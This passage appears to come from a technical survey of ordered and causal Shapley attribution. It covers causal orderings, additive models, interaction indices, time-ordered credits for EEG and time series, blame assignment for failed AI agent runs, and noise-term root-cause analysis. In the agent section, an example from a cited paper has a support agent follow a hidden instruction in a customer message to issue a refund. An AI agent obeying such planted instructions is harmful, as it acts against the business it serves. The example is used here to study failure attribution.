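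The mobile network data are the closest to a real root-cause analysis. They contain 19.3 million rows from a telecom operator, and the target is download speed. Domain experts arranged 78 features in ten groups, including spectrum, cell load, interference and channel quality, and drew a causal graph of the groups. The graph allows 1,134 orderings of the groups, but only 62 distinct sets of groups can appear at the start of an ordering, so Kelen and colleagues had to train only 62 models.

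Together the groups reduced the variance from 93.35 to 41.28. Cell load and spectrum received the most credit, about 15 and 14 units. The interaction term was 2.80, or 5% of the total reduction. The credit for some groups still depended noticeably on the type of model. For example, dimensioning (how much capacity a cell has) received 0.84 with GAMs and 1.59 with unrestricted models.

These modest differences don't imply that the causal order is correct or that there are no confounders, although Kelen and colleagues take them as a sign of both. The interaction term compares two models that both use all ten groups, so it would be 2.80 under any order. A hidden common cause can also act additively, which produces no interaction.

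### Is explaining a GAM explaining the model?

One objection is that the GAM is a different model. If a bank uses a neural network to reject applicants, credits computed from a GAM describe the GAM rather than the network used for those decisions.

The reply depends on what the attribution should be faithful to. An engineer looking for the source of slow downloads is interested in the data rather than the fitted function, so a GAM that predicts nearly as well is an equally good guide. For a deployed model, the analyst can fit the GAM, g, to the model's output f(x) instead of the real outcome, and report f(x) − g(x) for each row as the part the additive explanation misses. The credits and this remainder still add up to the model's deviation from its average. If the remainder is large for the rejected applicant, the additive explanation is not good enough for that applicant, even if the GAM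 fits well on average.

Deploying the GAM itself removes the objection. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found no consistent advantage for either GAMs or neural networks. Neural networks tended to do better with more data and more predictors, though their lead narrowed over time.

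Many recent additive models include terms for pairs of features. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested one on 300 tabular datasets, where it ranked in the top third of more than 30 models. Versions with only single-feature terms did worse. But pair terms bring back the synergy that using only single-feature terms was supposed to remove, so their contributions should be reported separately. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the learned terms are also often too irregular to check against domain knowledge, and replaces each with a simple Gaussian bump. On six benchmarks, the resulting model was as accurate as standard GAMs and nearly as accurate as models with unrestricted pair terms.

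### Giving the interaction its own credit

Another remedy is to credit interacting features as a group instead of dividing their synergy between them, as *Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) does. In the paper's example, f = X1 + 2·X2·X3, the features are independent with mean zero, and all equal 1 in the row being explained. Symmetric Shapley values give each feature 1, while Shapley Sets gives 1 to X1 and 2 to the group of X2 and X3. The method finds the groups with a version of the two-order check. It tests a feature against many others at once and splits those others in half when it detects an interaction.

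Longitude and latitude are a natural group when predicting house prices, because neither is very informative without the other. Grouping suits ordered attribution less well when it joins a cause to its effect, because the credits no longer distinguish the two. This happens automatically under the conditional value function, where Sivill and Flach's test also groups a feature with its copy. To keep the source and the copy separate, an analyst should detect groups with the marginal value function, which responds only to interactions in the model. The groups must also fit the causal graph. If A causes B and B causes C, a group of A and C can't be placed in the order, because B would have to come both before and after it.

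Interaction indices keep the individual features and add a separate credit for each pair. Faith-Shap chooses these credits so that their sums approximate v(S) as closely as possible over all sets S, with Shapley's weights on the errors and an exact match for the empty and full sets. With two features, the credits are simply the dividends:

| Example | X1 | X2 | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied feature, both equal to 1 | ½ | ½ | −½ |
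| XOR, inputs differ | 0 | 0 | ½ |

Symmetric Shapley values are ¼ and ¼ in both rows, but the extra column distinguishes the rows. This requires no feature order, and a reader with causal knowledge can decide which feature should receive the −½. When there are three features and only single features and pairs receive credit, Faith-Shap distributes the three-way dividend by adding half of it to each pair's credit and subtracting a sixth of it from each single feature's credit.

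Tsai and colleagues show why the spreading matters with an example of 11 people working on a task that needs at least two. Each person contributes 1, and friction within each pair subtracts 0.2, so the full team produces 11 − 55 × 0.2 = 0. An earlier index, Shapley–Taylor, sets each person's score to what they produce alone, which is zero, and also gives every pair zero. Faith-Shap gives each person about 0.95 and each pair about −0.19, close to the true contributions of 1 and −0.2.

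These indices take a lot of computation because there are so many pairs. *TT-FSI* (2026) develops a more scalable way to compute Faith-Shap. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) fit a tree-based stand-in for v, compute its interactions exactly and then correct for the difference between the stand-in and v. Even with faster computation, a pair's credit under the conditional value function still mixes interaction in the model with dependence in the data.

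### Choosing a scale on which effects add up

Some interactions come from the scale of the output. Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, so effects that add up in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), interact after conversion to probabilities. Kelen and colleagues therefore recommend explaining a classifier's log-odds.

Suppose a model's log-odds are −4 + 2·x1 + 2·x2, where x1 and x2 are independent fair coins with values 0 and 1, and both come up 1. On the probability scale, the feature that comes first in the order gets 12 percentage points and the other gets 19. On the log-odds scale, each gets 1, whichever comes first.

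This works if the calculation averages log-odds over the absent features. Taking the log-odds of an average probability brings the interaction back, and the credits become 0.65 for the first feature and 0.80 for the second. Neither version helps with XOR, which is not additive on either scale. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) measured how well an additive formula fitted a model's outputs on a language-inference task. The median R² was 0.03 for probabilities and 0.33 for log-odds. These values are not directly comparable because the targets differ, but even the log-odds were far from additive.

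Log-odds are also harder to understand. *Rethinking Log Odds* (2022) gives the example of a feature that multiplies the odds by five, which raises a 10% risk to about 36% and a 50% risk to 83%. The choice of scale can change which features appear most important, as *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) found.

### Moving one feature at a time

Priority sweeping varies one feature's weight so that the feature tends to join earlier or later. This extends the two-order check to all the feature's possible neighbours. Credit that falls as the feature joins later suggests redundancy, while credit that rises suggests synergy.

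Lee and colleagues varied the weight of each of the 12 census features from 1/256 to 256, using their more detailed precedence graph. Age, sex and race received less credit when they joined later, while native country, relationship and occupation received more. Credit was least stable for native country and relationship, and hardly changed for marital status and capital loss.

Capital gain's credit was lowest at intermediate weights and higher at either end. Splitting the orderings by the positions of two other features shows why. Contributions are in percentage points of the average probability assigned to the correct class.

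| Position of capital gain | Share of orderings | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| After marital status, before capital loss | 39% | 1.66 |
| After both | 46% | 1.81 |
| Before both | 11% | 1.84 |
| After capital loss, before marital status | 4% | 2.04 |

Capital gain contributes less once marital status is known (a redundancy) and more once capital loss is known (a synergy). Its overall credit of about 1.76 averages over both interactions, so neither is visible from that number alone.

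A sweep never places a cause after its own effect, so it will not detect synergy between a root cause and its descendant, which an ordered attribution credits to the descendant. Detecting this synergy still requires the two-order check.

### What to report

Readers can judge an ordered attribution only if the author states the choices behind it and the results of these checks. The right-hand column applies this to the two features from Communities and Crime.

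| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| What the attribution describes | Crime rates across communities, not a deployed model |
| Meaning of "root cause" | An upstream feature |
| Value function and how it was estimated | Conditional, with a separate model for each set of features |
| Order and the reasons for it | Age before marital status, assuming no common cause such as a local university |
| Scale and data | Share of variance, about 220 held-out communities |
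| Credits in both orders | Age first: 7.6 for age, 15.1 for marital status. Age second: 13.5 and 9.2 |
| Interaction | W = +5.9; a GAM explains 11.9 points less |

With many features, authors can limit the last two rows to the cause-and-effect pairs with the largest credits. They should also report the number of orderings sampled, any weights on them, and the symmetric credits computed with the same value function, so that readers can separate the effect of the order from other effects.

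## Inputs ordered in time

A causal graph usually leaves some features unordered, but time can put all of a model's inputs in a single sequence. With T time steps, only one ordering is then allowed, and the credit of step t is

φ(t) = v({1, …, t}) − v({1, …, t − 1})

The credit for step t is the change in the expected output when step t becomes known after all the earlier steps. Suppose a model predicts floods from three days of rainfall. The expected risk is 5% before any reading, 20% given Monday's, 60% given Monday's and Tuesday's, and 62% given all three. Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday therefore get credits of 15, 40 and 2 percentage points. Wednesday's reading might be just as informative as Tuesday's on its own, but the earlier readings already provide most of that information.

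A single order also shortens the calculation, because T steps require only T + 1 values of v instead of 2^T. If several sensors take readings at the same moment, the analyst can treat those readings as one group or average over their possible orders.

Later steps can't cause earlier ones, so time rules out many wrong causal orders, but two steps may still share a hidden common cause. Time stamps also don't always match the order of events. For example, a hospital may record a diagnosis days after tests whose results the illness had already affected.

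### One second of a seizure

Frye and colleagues applied a time order to recordings of electrical activity in the brain (EEG). Each recording lasts one second, contains 178 measurements, and is labeled as seizure or non-seizure. They trained a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, and it classified 98.3% of the test recordings correctly.

As in the census experiment, their global credits divide the average probability assigned to the correct class. The classes are split 80 to 20, so a model that always outputs those two probabilities gives the correct class an average probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. That leaves at most about 0.32 to divide among the 178 steps.

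Under the time order, the credits fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 steps, which last about 0.14 seconds, while the symmetric credits varied by less than a factor of ten over the whole recording. Once the network has received those 25 steps, the other 153 add little.

To check this, Frye and colleagues trained a separate network on each prefix of the recording (the first step alone, the first two steps, and so on). They repeated this five times for each length. The accuracies closely followed the running total of the ordered credits, as the prefix rule predicts if the original network has learned the right probabilities. Someone designing a seizure detector could therefore use the credits to decide how long a recording needs to be.

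The contrast with the symmetric credits is harder to interpret because the value function changed along with the ordering, from marginal for the symmetric credits to conditional for the ordered ones. Symmetric conditional credits would probably be spread out too, since no part of the recording is special, but the experiment doesn't include them.

Most seizures last 30 to 120 seconds, so each one-second recording is an arbitrary snapshot from inside or outside a seizure. Frye and colleagues use this to explain why the symmetric credits are spread out. It also means that the credit concentrates at the start because of the order, and does not indicate when a seizure begins. All parts of the recording carry much the same information, and the part added first gets the credit for it.

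Running the calculation backwards, from step 178 to step 1, should therefore move most of the credit to the end of the recording. A step with information found nowhere else would keep its credit in both directions. To study onset, researchers would need recordings that begin before the seizure does. Even then, a jump in credit would only mark when the network could detect or predict the seizure.

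### Two distant steps that matter only together

Suppose the input is a sequence of 100 independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and the label is 1 if flips 3 and 90 differ. This is XOR again, so when the label is 1, the time order gives flip 90 the whole ½ and flip 3 nothing. The model has to store the value of flip 3 for 87 steps, but the ordered credits don't show this.

Retraining on prefixes would not reveal the problem, because the retrained models would be right half the time up to flip 89 and always right from flip 90 onwards, which matches the ordered credits. An analyst could safely cut the sequence off after flip 90, but deleting flip 3 would reduce the model's accuracy to chance. Low ordered credits can therefore justify removing steps only from the end of a sequence.

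The backward calculation does reveal the problem, because it swaps the two credits. Averaging the two directions gives ¼ each, which matches the symmetric credits. Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, use a general result that explains the match: if no dividend involves more than two inputs, any ordering and its reverse average to the exact symmetric Shapley values. In that case, the dividend formula also gives

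backward credit of t − forward credit of t = Σ over later steps j of m({t, j}) − Σ over earlier steps j of m({t, j})

For flip 3 the difference is ½, which comes from its synergy with flip 90. Computing credits in both directions takes about 2T values of v, so it adds little computation to any time-ordered attribution. When three or more inputs interact, the average of the two directions only approximates the symmetric values.

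### How sequence methods treat time

Most Shapley methods for sequences do not add the inputs in time order. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) treats each event in a sequence as a feature and weights all orderings equally. It replaces an absent event with the average feature values from the training data.

The method uses time only in a shortcut for long sequences. It splits the sequence into an older and a newer part and computes each part's Shapley value. It moves the split back in time until the older part's credit falls below a threshold, then treats all the events in that part as one. On a bank's data about stolen accounts, this reduced the median length from 138.5 events to 14.

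The latest event received 41% of the fraud score on average. In one case it received only 0.001 of a score of 0.84, while a change to the account settings four events earlier received 0.48. Bento and colleagues conclude that the earlier events had already given the model enough information. But a symmetric credit near zero could also result from positive and negative contributions cancelling out. A time-ordered credit would test their conclusion directly, because the last event's credit would be the amount it adds to the score after all earlier events are included.

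Other methods differ mainly in which parts of the data they treat as a single input. *WindowSHAP* uses windows of consecutive time steps, and *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) combines groups of variables with stretches of time. If an analyst needs a score for every time point, *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) recommends dividing a segment's credit equally among its points. Giving each point the full credit would make the total too large.

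*TempShap* uses the smallest possible inputs, single readings of one variable at one time, and restores them in random order. In tests on weather, electricity and exchange-rate data, Zhao and colleagues found that no type of model consistently relied on more recent readings than another. *What Places an Action Boundary?* (2026) also uses random orders, to explain where a model places the start or end of an action in a video. It averages over the orders because a moment's contribution depends on which other moments are already visible.

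Methods for time series must also choose a value function. *Feature Importance for Time Series Data* (Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni, 2022) derives formulas for linear models that predict a series from its own past values. The credits have the same form as the marginal credits of any linear model, so if the model uses only yesterday's value, earlier days get zero credit, however strongly they influenced yesterday's value. *GRAIL* (2026) instead generates the missing parts of a series based on the known parts, which keeps the series realistic.

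Villani and colleagues also introduce *Time Consistent SHAP*, which, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, recomputes Shapley values separately for prefixes of the series. This brings time into the calculation without fixing one order for all the inputs.

The order in which a method adds inputs is different from their position in the sequence. *OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) studies position by moving inputs around. In its toy example, someone draws three hats, then a bag, then two right-hand gloves. Hats are worth something only if they come after a bag, so this sequence is worth nothing. Its ordinary Shapley values and time-ordered credits are all zero. *OrdShap* shuffles the items and shows that the hats would have had value later in the sequence. An asymmetric Shapley value keeps every item in place and changes only the order in which the items become known.

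### A test that forbids indirect credit

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), a paper from July 2026, sets a standard that time-ordered credits fail by design. It first defines a graph of the model, with an arrow from an input to a forecast only if the forecast still depends on that input once all the other inputs and forecasts are known. An explanation also produces a graph, with an arrow for every score above some threshold. The explanation is DAG-faithful if the two graphs imply the same independences. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a graph of arrows without loops.)

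The paper reduces this to two conditions. On-manifold evaluation requires the same scores for any two models that agree on all data that can occur. Conditional separation requires a score of zero for an input if the output does not depend on it once the other inputs are known.

To test existing methods, the paper uses a series with two time steps and three models:

f1 = β·x2

f2 = β·x2 + γ·x1

f3 = β·x2 + γ·(x2 − δ·x1)

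For f1 and f2, X2 equals δ·X1 plus independent noise. For f3, X2 equals δ·X1 exactly, so the bracket is zero for all real data and f3 makes the same predictions as f1. X1 should therefore score zero under f1 and f3 but not under f2. The table shows X1's scores.

| Method | f1 | f2 | f3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 0 | above 0 | 0 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
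| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT and WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP fail only on f3, where their replacements for absent inputs create impossible rows. FIT and WinIT avoid that error by drawing realistic replacements, but they miss the real effect of X1 in f2. Dynamask, which learns which parts of a series it can blur without changing the prediction, is the only method that passes all three tests. It passes narrowly, since the paper counts a score of 0.01 as a success for Dynamask under f2 but as a failure for TS-MULE under f1.

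The paper's theorem about SHAP conflicts with this table. The proof uses a model like f1 and states that both marginal and conditional SHAP give credit to X1, whose influence runs entirely through X2. Marginal SHAP can't do that because f1 doesn't contain x1, and the table shows a score of 0.00 for KernelSHAP. The argument holds for the conditional version. For the marginal version, f3 would have been the right example. (The paper's phrase "marginal conditioning" means conditioning on a single input, which has little to do with the marginal value function.)

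Conditional separation can also contradict efficiency. When X2 equals δ·X1 exactly, each input determines the other, so the output is independent of each input given the other. Conditional separation then requires both inputs to score zero, but efficiency requires the output's variation to be divided between them. The paper still draws an arrow from X2 to the forecast in this case.

We can run the same three tests on ordered credits. Let β = 2, δ = 0.5 and γ = 1, which makes f1 the model 2·x2 from earlier sections. X1 and the noise are standard normal. The row is x1 = x2 = 1 for f1 and f2, and x1 = 1, x2 = 0.5 for f3.

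| Credit to X1 | f1 | f2 | f3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, either order | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Conditional, X1 first | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Conditional, X2 first | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

Adding the later step before X1 passes all three tests, because X1 is then credited only with what it adds to everything else. This doesn't extend to longer series, where only one step can be added last.

Under f1, the time order again credits X1 with its influence through X2. X2 gets credit only for the effect of its noise term, a kind of attribution the next section covers. An analyst looking for root causes, here meaning upstream inputs, wants this result, but DAG-faithfulness requires a score of zero for X1.

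A score of zero is right for an engineer who wants to know which readings the forecast uses directly, but it would mislead one who wants to know where an unusual forecast started, so no single score can serve both. Failing the test therefore doesn't count against time-ordered credits when they are used to find where an unusual forecast started.

### Which step made an agent fail?

AI agents are systems, usually built on a language model, that carry out a task in steps such as searching, running code or sending a message. When a run fails, its steps are the ordered inputs and the failure is the output. Unlike researchers studying EEG recordings, developers can often run the agent again from any step.

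*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Blaming the step that issued the refund would miss the decision one step earlier.

To find that decision, Shah's method keeps all the steps before step k, lets the agent choose step k again, and continues the run to the end. It does this many times and measures how much the failure rate drops. The agent's choices are partly random, so repeated runs can end differently.

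These re-runs exaggerate the effect of early steps because they also redo everything that follows. Suppose a run has three steps and fails only when the second goes wrong, which happens 30% of the time. After a failed run, restarting from step 2 lowers the failure rate from 100% to 30%. Restarting from step 1 lowers it just as much, because step 2 is run again. Restarting from step 3 leaves it at 100%. Shah therefore selects the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, which here is step 2.

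Time-ordered credits offer another solution. Let v(S) be the probability of failure when the steps in S stay as they were and the agent chooses the others again. A re-run from step k then measures

v(all steps) − v(steps before k)

which is the sum of the ordered credits of step k and every later step. Subtracting the effect of a re-run from step k + 1 leaves the credit of step k alone. In the example, effects of 70, 70 and 0 percentage points become credits of 0, 70 and 0. This requires no additional runs.

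### When a failure needs two errors

Shah also tests a simulated run with three steps, which fails only if the first two both go wrong. The third step is irrelevant. The stated total credit of 1 − q² = 0.91 implies that each error has probability q = 0.3. The probability of failure is then 0.09 if the agent chooses every step again, 0.3 if one error is kept, and 1 if both are.

Whichever error joins first adds 0.21, and the other adds 0.70. The symmetric credits are therefore 0.455 each, close to Shah's estimates of 0.44 and 0.45. In time order, the first error gets 0.21 and the second gets 0.70. The effects of re-running from each step are 0.91 and 0.70, which sum to 1.61, far more than the total credit of 0.91.

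Many researchers who study agent failures use a different rule. *HPFA* (Zhu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) defines the root cause as the earliest step whose correction can make the run succeed. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) use similar definitions based on *Who&When*, a benchmark of failed agent runs. In Shah's simulation, this rule selects the first error because correcting it is enough to prevent the failure.

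The table compares the rules on this failure and on one that either error alone is enough to cause. In the second case, the probability of failure is 0.51 before anything is known and 1 once either error is present.

| Rule | Both errors needed | Either error enough |
|---|---|---|
| Time-ordered credit | 0.21, 0.70 | 0.49, 0 |
| Symmetric credit | 0.455, 0.455 | 0.245, 0.245 |
| Latest step with an effect | Second error | First error |
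| Earliest step whose correction rescues the run | First error | First error |

The rules that use time agree when the errors are redundant but disagree when they are synergistic, for the same reason that the later input to XOR gets all the credit.

Zhu and colleagues justify choosing the earliest step by treating later repairable steps as consequences of it. That is reasonable when an agent misreads a number and then repeats it, but in Shah's simulation the first error does not cause the second.

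Their formal definition also has a loophole. The definition requires only that some replacement for a step leads to success, and it lets the agent choose all the later steps again. An irrelevant step before the first error can therefore qualify if the new run happens to avoid the error.

Deng and colleagues narrow this loophole by requiring the step itself to be wrong. In one of their examples, an agent must count the films that appear in two rankings. It retrieves a correct table at step 12, overlooks a film in it at step 16, and reports five films instead of six at step 19. Re-running from step 12 might well succeed, but the first mistake is at step 16.

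The best rule depends on the developer's goal. A developer who wants to save a failed run while repeating as little work as possible needs the latest step that can still change the result. One who is monitoring a run needs the time-ordered credits, which show the risk rising from 9% to 30% and then to 100%. For preventing future failures, an equal split describes the errors best, because eliminating either one would reduce the failure rate from 9% to zero.

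Benchmark scores measure agreement with only one of these rules. Shah reports that the best method identified the responsible step in *Who&When* with about 14% accuracy. Deng and colleagues have since reached 52.7% on the benchmark's 184 failed runs, and 80.3% on 300 text-based runs from its successor, *Who&When Pro*. A method that names the second of two necessary errors would lose points on *Who&When*, even if the developer wanted to find the last point at which the run could have been saved.

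Symmetric credits are less practical for agents because they require keeping a later step while the agent chooses earlier ones again. This may produce a run that makes no sense, such as a refund for an order the agent never looked up. Such runs are the equivalent of impossible rows. The time order avoids them because it keeps only the beginning of the actual run.

*SkillShapley* (2026), which assigns Shapley values to the individual steps in an agent's instructions, describes a related problem. Removing a step from the middle of a tightly connected procedure can make every later step fail. The removed step then gets a large Shapley value, even if it contributes little of its own.

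## Attributing to noise terms or to edges to find root causes

A causal graph can guide an attribution without putting the features in order. We start by writing each feature as a function of its parents and its noise term:

X_j = g_j(parents of X_j, N_j)

We then replace each parent with its own function and repeat until only noise terms are left. The model's output is now a function of N1, …, Nn, and we divide it among them with the symmetric Shapley value. Each feature gets the credit of its noise term. In this section, a root cause is a noise term, so the feature with the most credit is the one whose deviation from the value its parents determine changed the output most.

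Noise terms are independent if the graph leaves out no common cause. The marginal, conditional and causal value functions then agree, and the calculation never creates impossible rows.

In the earlier example f = 2·x2, suppose X2 = 0.5·X1 + N2. Substituting gives f = N1 + 2·N2. In the row x1 = x2 = 1, N1 is 1 and N2 is 0.5, so each feature gets a credit of 1. Putting X1 first in the order gave the same credits.

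The two methods agree here because the expected output given the first k features in a causal order equals the expected output given their k noise terms. This holds in general, since the noise terms of a feature and all its ancestors determine that feature, and the remaining noise terms are independent of them. A causes-first attribution with the conditional value function therefore also adds noise terms one at a time, but only in orders that respect the graph. The noise method averages over all orders, so the two can differ only when noise terms interact.

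The squared example from Kelen and colleagues has such an interaction. In it, T = (X1 + X2)² and X2 = X1 + 2·Y, where Y is the noise term of X2, so T = (2·X1 + 2·Y)². With X1 first, X1 got 32 of the variance and X2 got 96. Each noise term alone explains 32, and their interaction explains 64. The noise method splits the interaction equally, so each feature gets 64.

### The dropped call in noise terms

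In the linked version of the dropped call, the phone runs the same version as the station 80% of the time. We can write this as X2 = X1 XOR N, where N equals 1 a fifth of the time. The station's version then cancels out of the model:

f = X1 XOR X2 = X1 XOR X1 XOR N = N

A dropped call has N = 1, and the average output is 0.2. The phone's noise term gets the whole 0.8 difference and the station gets nothing, which matches the ordered result.

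Under this equation, the zero is right about the process, because if the station had run the other version with the same noise, the phone would have run it too and the call would still have dropped. But the zero is wrong about the fitted function, whose output changes from 1 to 0 if we change X1 and hold X2 fixed.

A different equation can produce the same data. Suppose the phone copies the station's version 60% of the time, is stuck on version 0 another 20%, and on version 1 the remaining 20%. The two versions still match 80% of the time. But when the station runs version 1 and the phone is stuck on version 0, changing the station's version would have prevented the call from failing.

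| Expected output, or credit | Phone does the opposite | Phone is stuck on version 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Station's noise term known | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Phone's noise term known | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both known | 1 | 1 |
| Credit to the station | 0 | 0.25 |
| Credit to the phone | 0.8 | 0.55 |

The credits in the right-hand column equal the causal Shapley values, because being stuck on version 0 has the same effect as someone setting the phone to version 0. We can't tell which column applies from records of versions and dropped calls, but an engineer who inspects the phone might be able to.

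If the two versions are independent coin flips, the natural equation is X2 = N2. The noise terms are then the versions themselves, and the noise method gives each device ¼, whereas adding the station first gives 0 and ½. But the versions are also independent under the equation X2 = X1 XOR N, where N is a fair coin, and the noise method then gives 0 and ½ too.

*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2021) discusses the same ambiguity and partly defends it. If Y is a text X encrypted by XOR with a random key, nobody without the key can detect any dependence between X and Y. But X still contributed to Y, and a method that used only the joint distribution would miss this.

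### Explaining variation

The method in that paper, intrinsic causal contribution, explains why an outcome varies. Its value function measures how much knowing a set of noise terms reduces the outcome's uncertainty, such as its variance or entropy. The credits add up to the outcome's whole uncertainty, including the part from its own noise term.

In the paper's motivating example, train B runs late partly because it waited for a late train A, and B then delays train C. B's intrinsic contribution is only the delay that B itself added. In the chain from X1 through X2 and X3 to Y, described in the section on formal properties, each noise term contributes 25% of the variance of Y. The causes-first order gave the three features the same shares.

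We usually can't control a noise term, so Janzing and colleagues describe an intervention on the variable instead. We observe the parents, draw a new noise value from its usual distribution, and set the variable to the value its equation gives. For the phone, this means flipping a coin that comes up 1 a fifth of the time and making the phone mismatch the station when it does. The joint distribution of the versions stays the same, so any dependence between the coin and the outcome shows the phone's own influence.

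The credits depend on which variables the analyst includes. If X2 is an exact copy of X1, X2's noise term is constant and its contribution is zero. If the analyst leaves X1 out of the graph, the variation X2 inherited from X1 is treated as X2's own noise, and X2 gets the credit. Adding an exact copy between a cause and its effect doesn't change the credits, but removing a noisy intermediate variable can, because the Shapley average then runs over fewer sets.

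### Explaining an outlier

*Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2019) attributes single unusual events to noise terms. The outlier score of a value is −ln of the probability of a value at least as extreme. The value function is the logarithm of the same probability given the noise terms in S. It equals minus the score when no noise terms are known and 0 when all are known, so the credits add up to the score.

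In one of the paper's examples, Y = X + N, where X and N are independent standard normal variables. We observe x = 2 and y = 3, so N = 1. We can work out the credits using the upper tail.

| Known | Probability that Y is at least 3 | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.7% | −4.08 |
| N = 1 | 2.3% | −3.78 |
| X = 2 | 15.9% | −1.84 |
| Both | 100% | 0 |

X gets ½ × (2.24 + 3.78) = 3.01 and N gets ½ × (0.29 + 1.84) = 1.07. About three-quarters of the credit goes to X, even though Y is further from its mean (2.1 standard deviations, compared with 2 for X). Picking the most extreme variable would have identified the wrong one. A noise term's credit can be negative if a more ordinary value of that term would have made the outlier more extreme.

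The paper's experiments test a simpler quantity, the conditional outlier score, which measures how unusual a variable is given its parents. On 16 March 2019, the flow at a station below the meeting point of three English rivers was 9.58 standard deviations from its mean, but only 2.39 from what the regression predicted given the flow upstream. The graph omits the weather, which affects all the rivers. On 13 March the conditional scores were high at every station, and the paper suggests heavy rain as the reason. An omitted common cause like this violates the assumption of independent noise terms, and the method would divide the credit among the stations.

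### Explaining a diagnosis

Strobl and Lasko (2022), in *Identifying Patient-Specific Root Causes of Disease*, argue that outliers are the wrong target in medicine, because some outliers don't cause disease and disease can arise without one. They attribute the log-odds of a diagnosis to noise terms, and call a variable a root cause for a patient if its noise term affects the diagnosis and has a positive Shapley value.

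They assume that the variables are linear functions of their parents, that at most one noise term is normally distributed, and that the log-odds are linear in the variables. These assumptions allow an algorithm to recover the graph and the noise terms from data, so nobody has to supply the graph. The credit is then simple to compute:

credit of X_j = (noise term of X_j) × (its coefficient in a logistic regression of the diagnosis on the noise terms)

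When the log-odds are 2·x2 and X2 = 0.5·X1 + N2, the coefficients of X1 and N2 are 1 and 2, which gives the same credits as above. X1 and N2 don't interact on the log-odds scale, so attributing the log-odds with causes first would give them too.

*Counterfactual Formulation of Patient-Specific Root Causes of Disease* (Strobl, 2023) illustrates the definition with a man whose wife dies suddenly. He becomes depressed, starts drinking and develops cirrhosis. The death is the root cause because the depression and the drinking followed from it in the usual way, even though the drinking is closest to the disease. The paper derives the credits by comparing the patient with an average person whose noise terms take random values.

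On the probability scale, these credits sum to the patient's risk minus the disease's overall prevalence. For a patient with a 60% risk, the total is 50 percentage points if 10% of the population has the disease and 30 if 30% does. Strobl's claim that the total doesn't depend on prevalence therefore can't be right in general.

### Systems that change over time

Noise terms can also locate a fault in time, because each variable has a separate noise term at every time step. In *Counterfactual-based Root Cause Analysis for Dynamical Systems*, Weilbach, Gerwinn and colleagues (2024) recover these terms from a failed run, replace one with a normal value, and simulate the run to check whether the failure would still have occurred.

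A fault may also change how a variable responds to its parents, as when a valve stops reacting to pressure. The method can therefore also replace a variable's equation with its normal version. On a simulated linear system, a linear model that replaced only the noise found the root cause in 29% of 20 failures. Replacing both the noise and the equation found it in all of them.

There are too many sets of variables and time steps to compute exact Shapley values, so Weilbach and colleagues score each repair on its own. They justify this by assuming that two root causes rarely occur at the same moment. But if two faults do occur together and either is enough to cause the failure, repairing only one doesn't prevent it, so neither gets credit. The full Shapley value would divide the credit between them.

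They also traced the river flood of March 2019 to Henthorn, an upstream station. But when they simulated normal behaviour at that station, the flow downstream still stayed above the threshold. They suspect unobserved influences such as rain.

### How reliable are the credits?

Most of these methods need a correct graph, noise terms that can be recovered from the data, and no hidden common causes. Additive noise is easy to recover because it equals the variable minus its prediction from its parents. In the stuck-phone example, the noise can't always be recovered, because when both devices run version 0, the phone may have copied the station or may have been stuck.

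In *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis*, Yokoyama, Shingaki and colleagues (2024) tested the Shapley method for outliers in simulations. They added an anomaly to one variable and counted a success if that variable received the most credit. Ordinary noise ranged from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.5. When the anomaly was smaller than that average, the credit often went to the wrong variable. In one set-up, X1 caused X2 and the anomaly was in X2, but X1 tended to get the credit if the anomaly was smaller than the coefficient on the arrow from X1 to X2.

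Some of these failures are not really attribution errors. With an anomaly of 0.3, another variable's ordinary noise may have moved the target further in that row. The credit is then correct for that row but doesn't help an engineer find the broken part. Yokoyama and colleagues also list as a difficulty that the method misses anomalies in a variable with almost no effect on the target, although such a variable can hardly be the target's root cause.

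They then added one to three false arrows to the graph. Accuracy was about 66% for an anomaly of 0.5, 85% for 0.7 and 99% for 0.9, and the number of false arrows made almost no difference. Missing arrows are more harmful. Weilbach and colleagues' method found the root cause in only 47% of cases when they removed one of a graph's four arrows, but in 82% or 100%, depending on the model, when they added one. A regression can learn to ignore the extra input that a false arrow gives it, but when an arrow is missing, inherited variation looks like noise.

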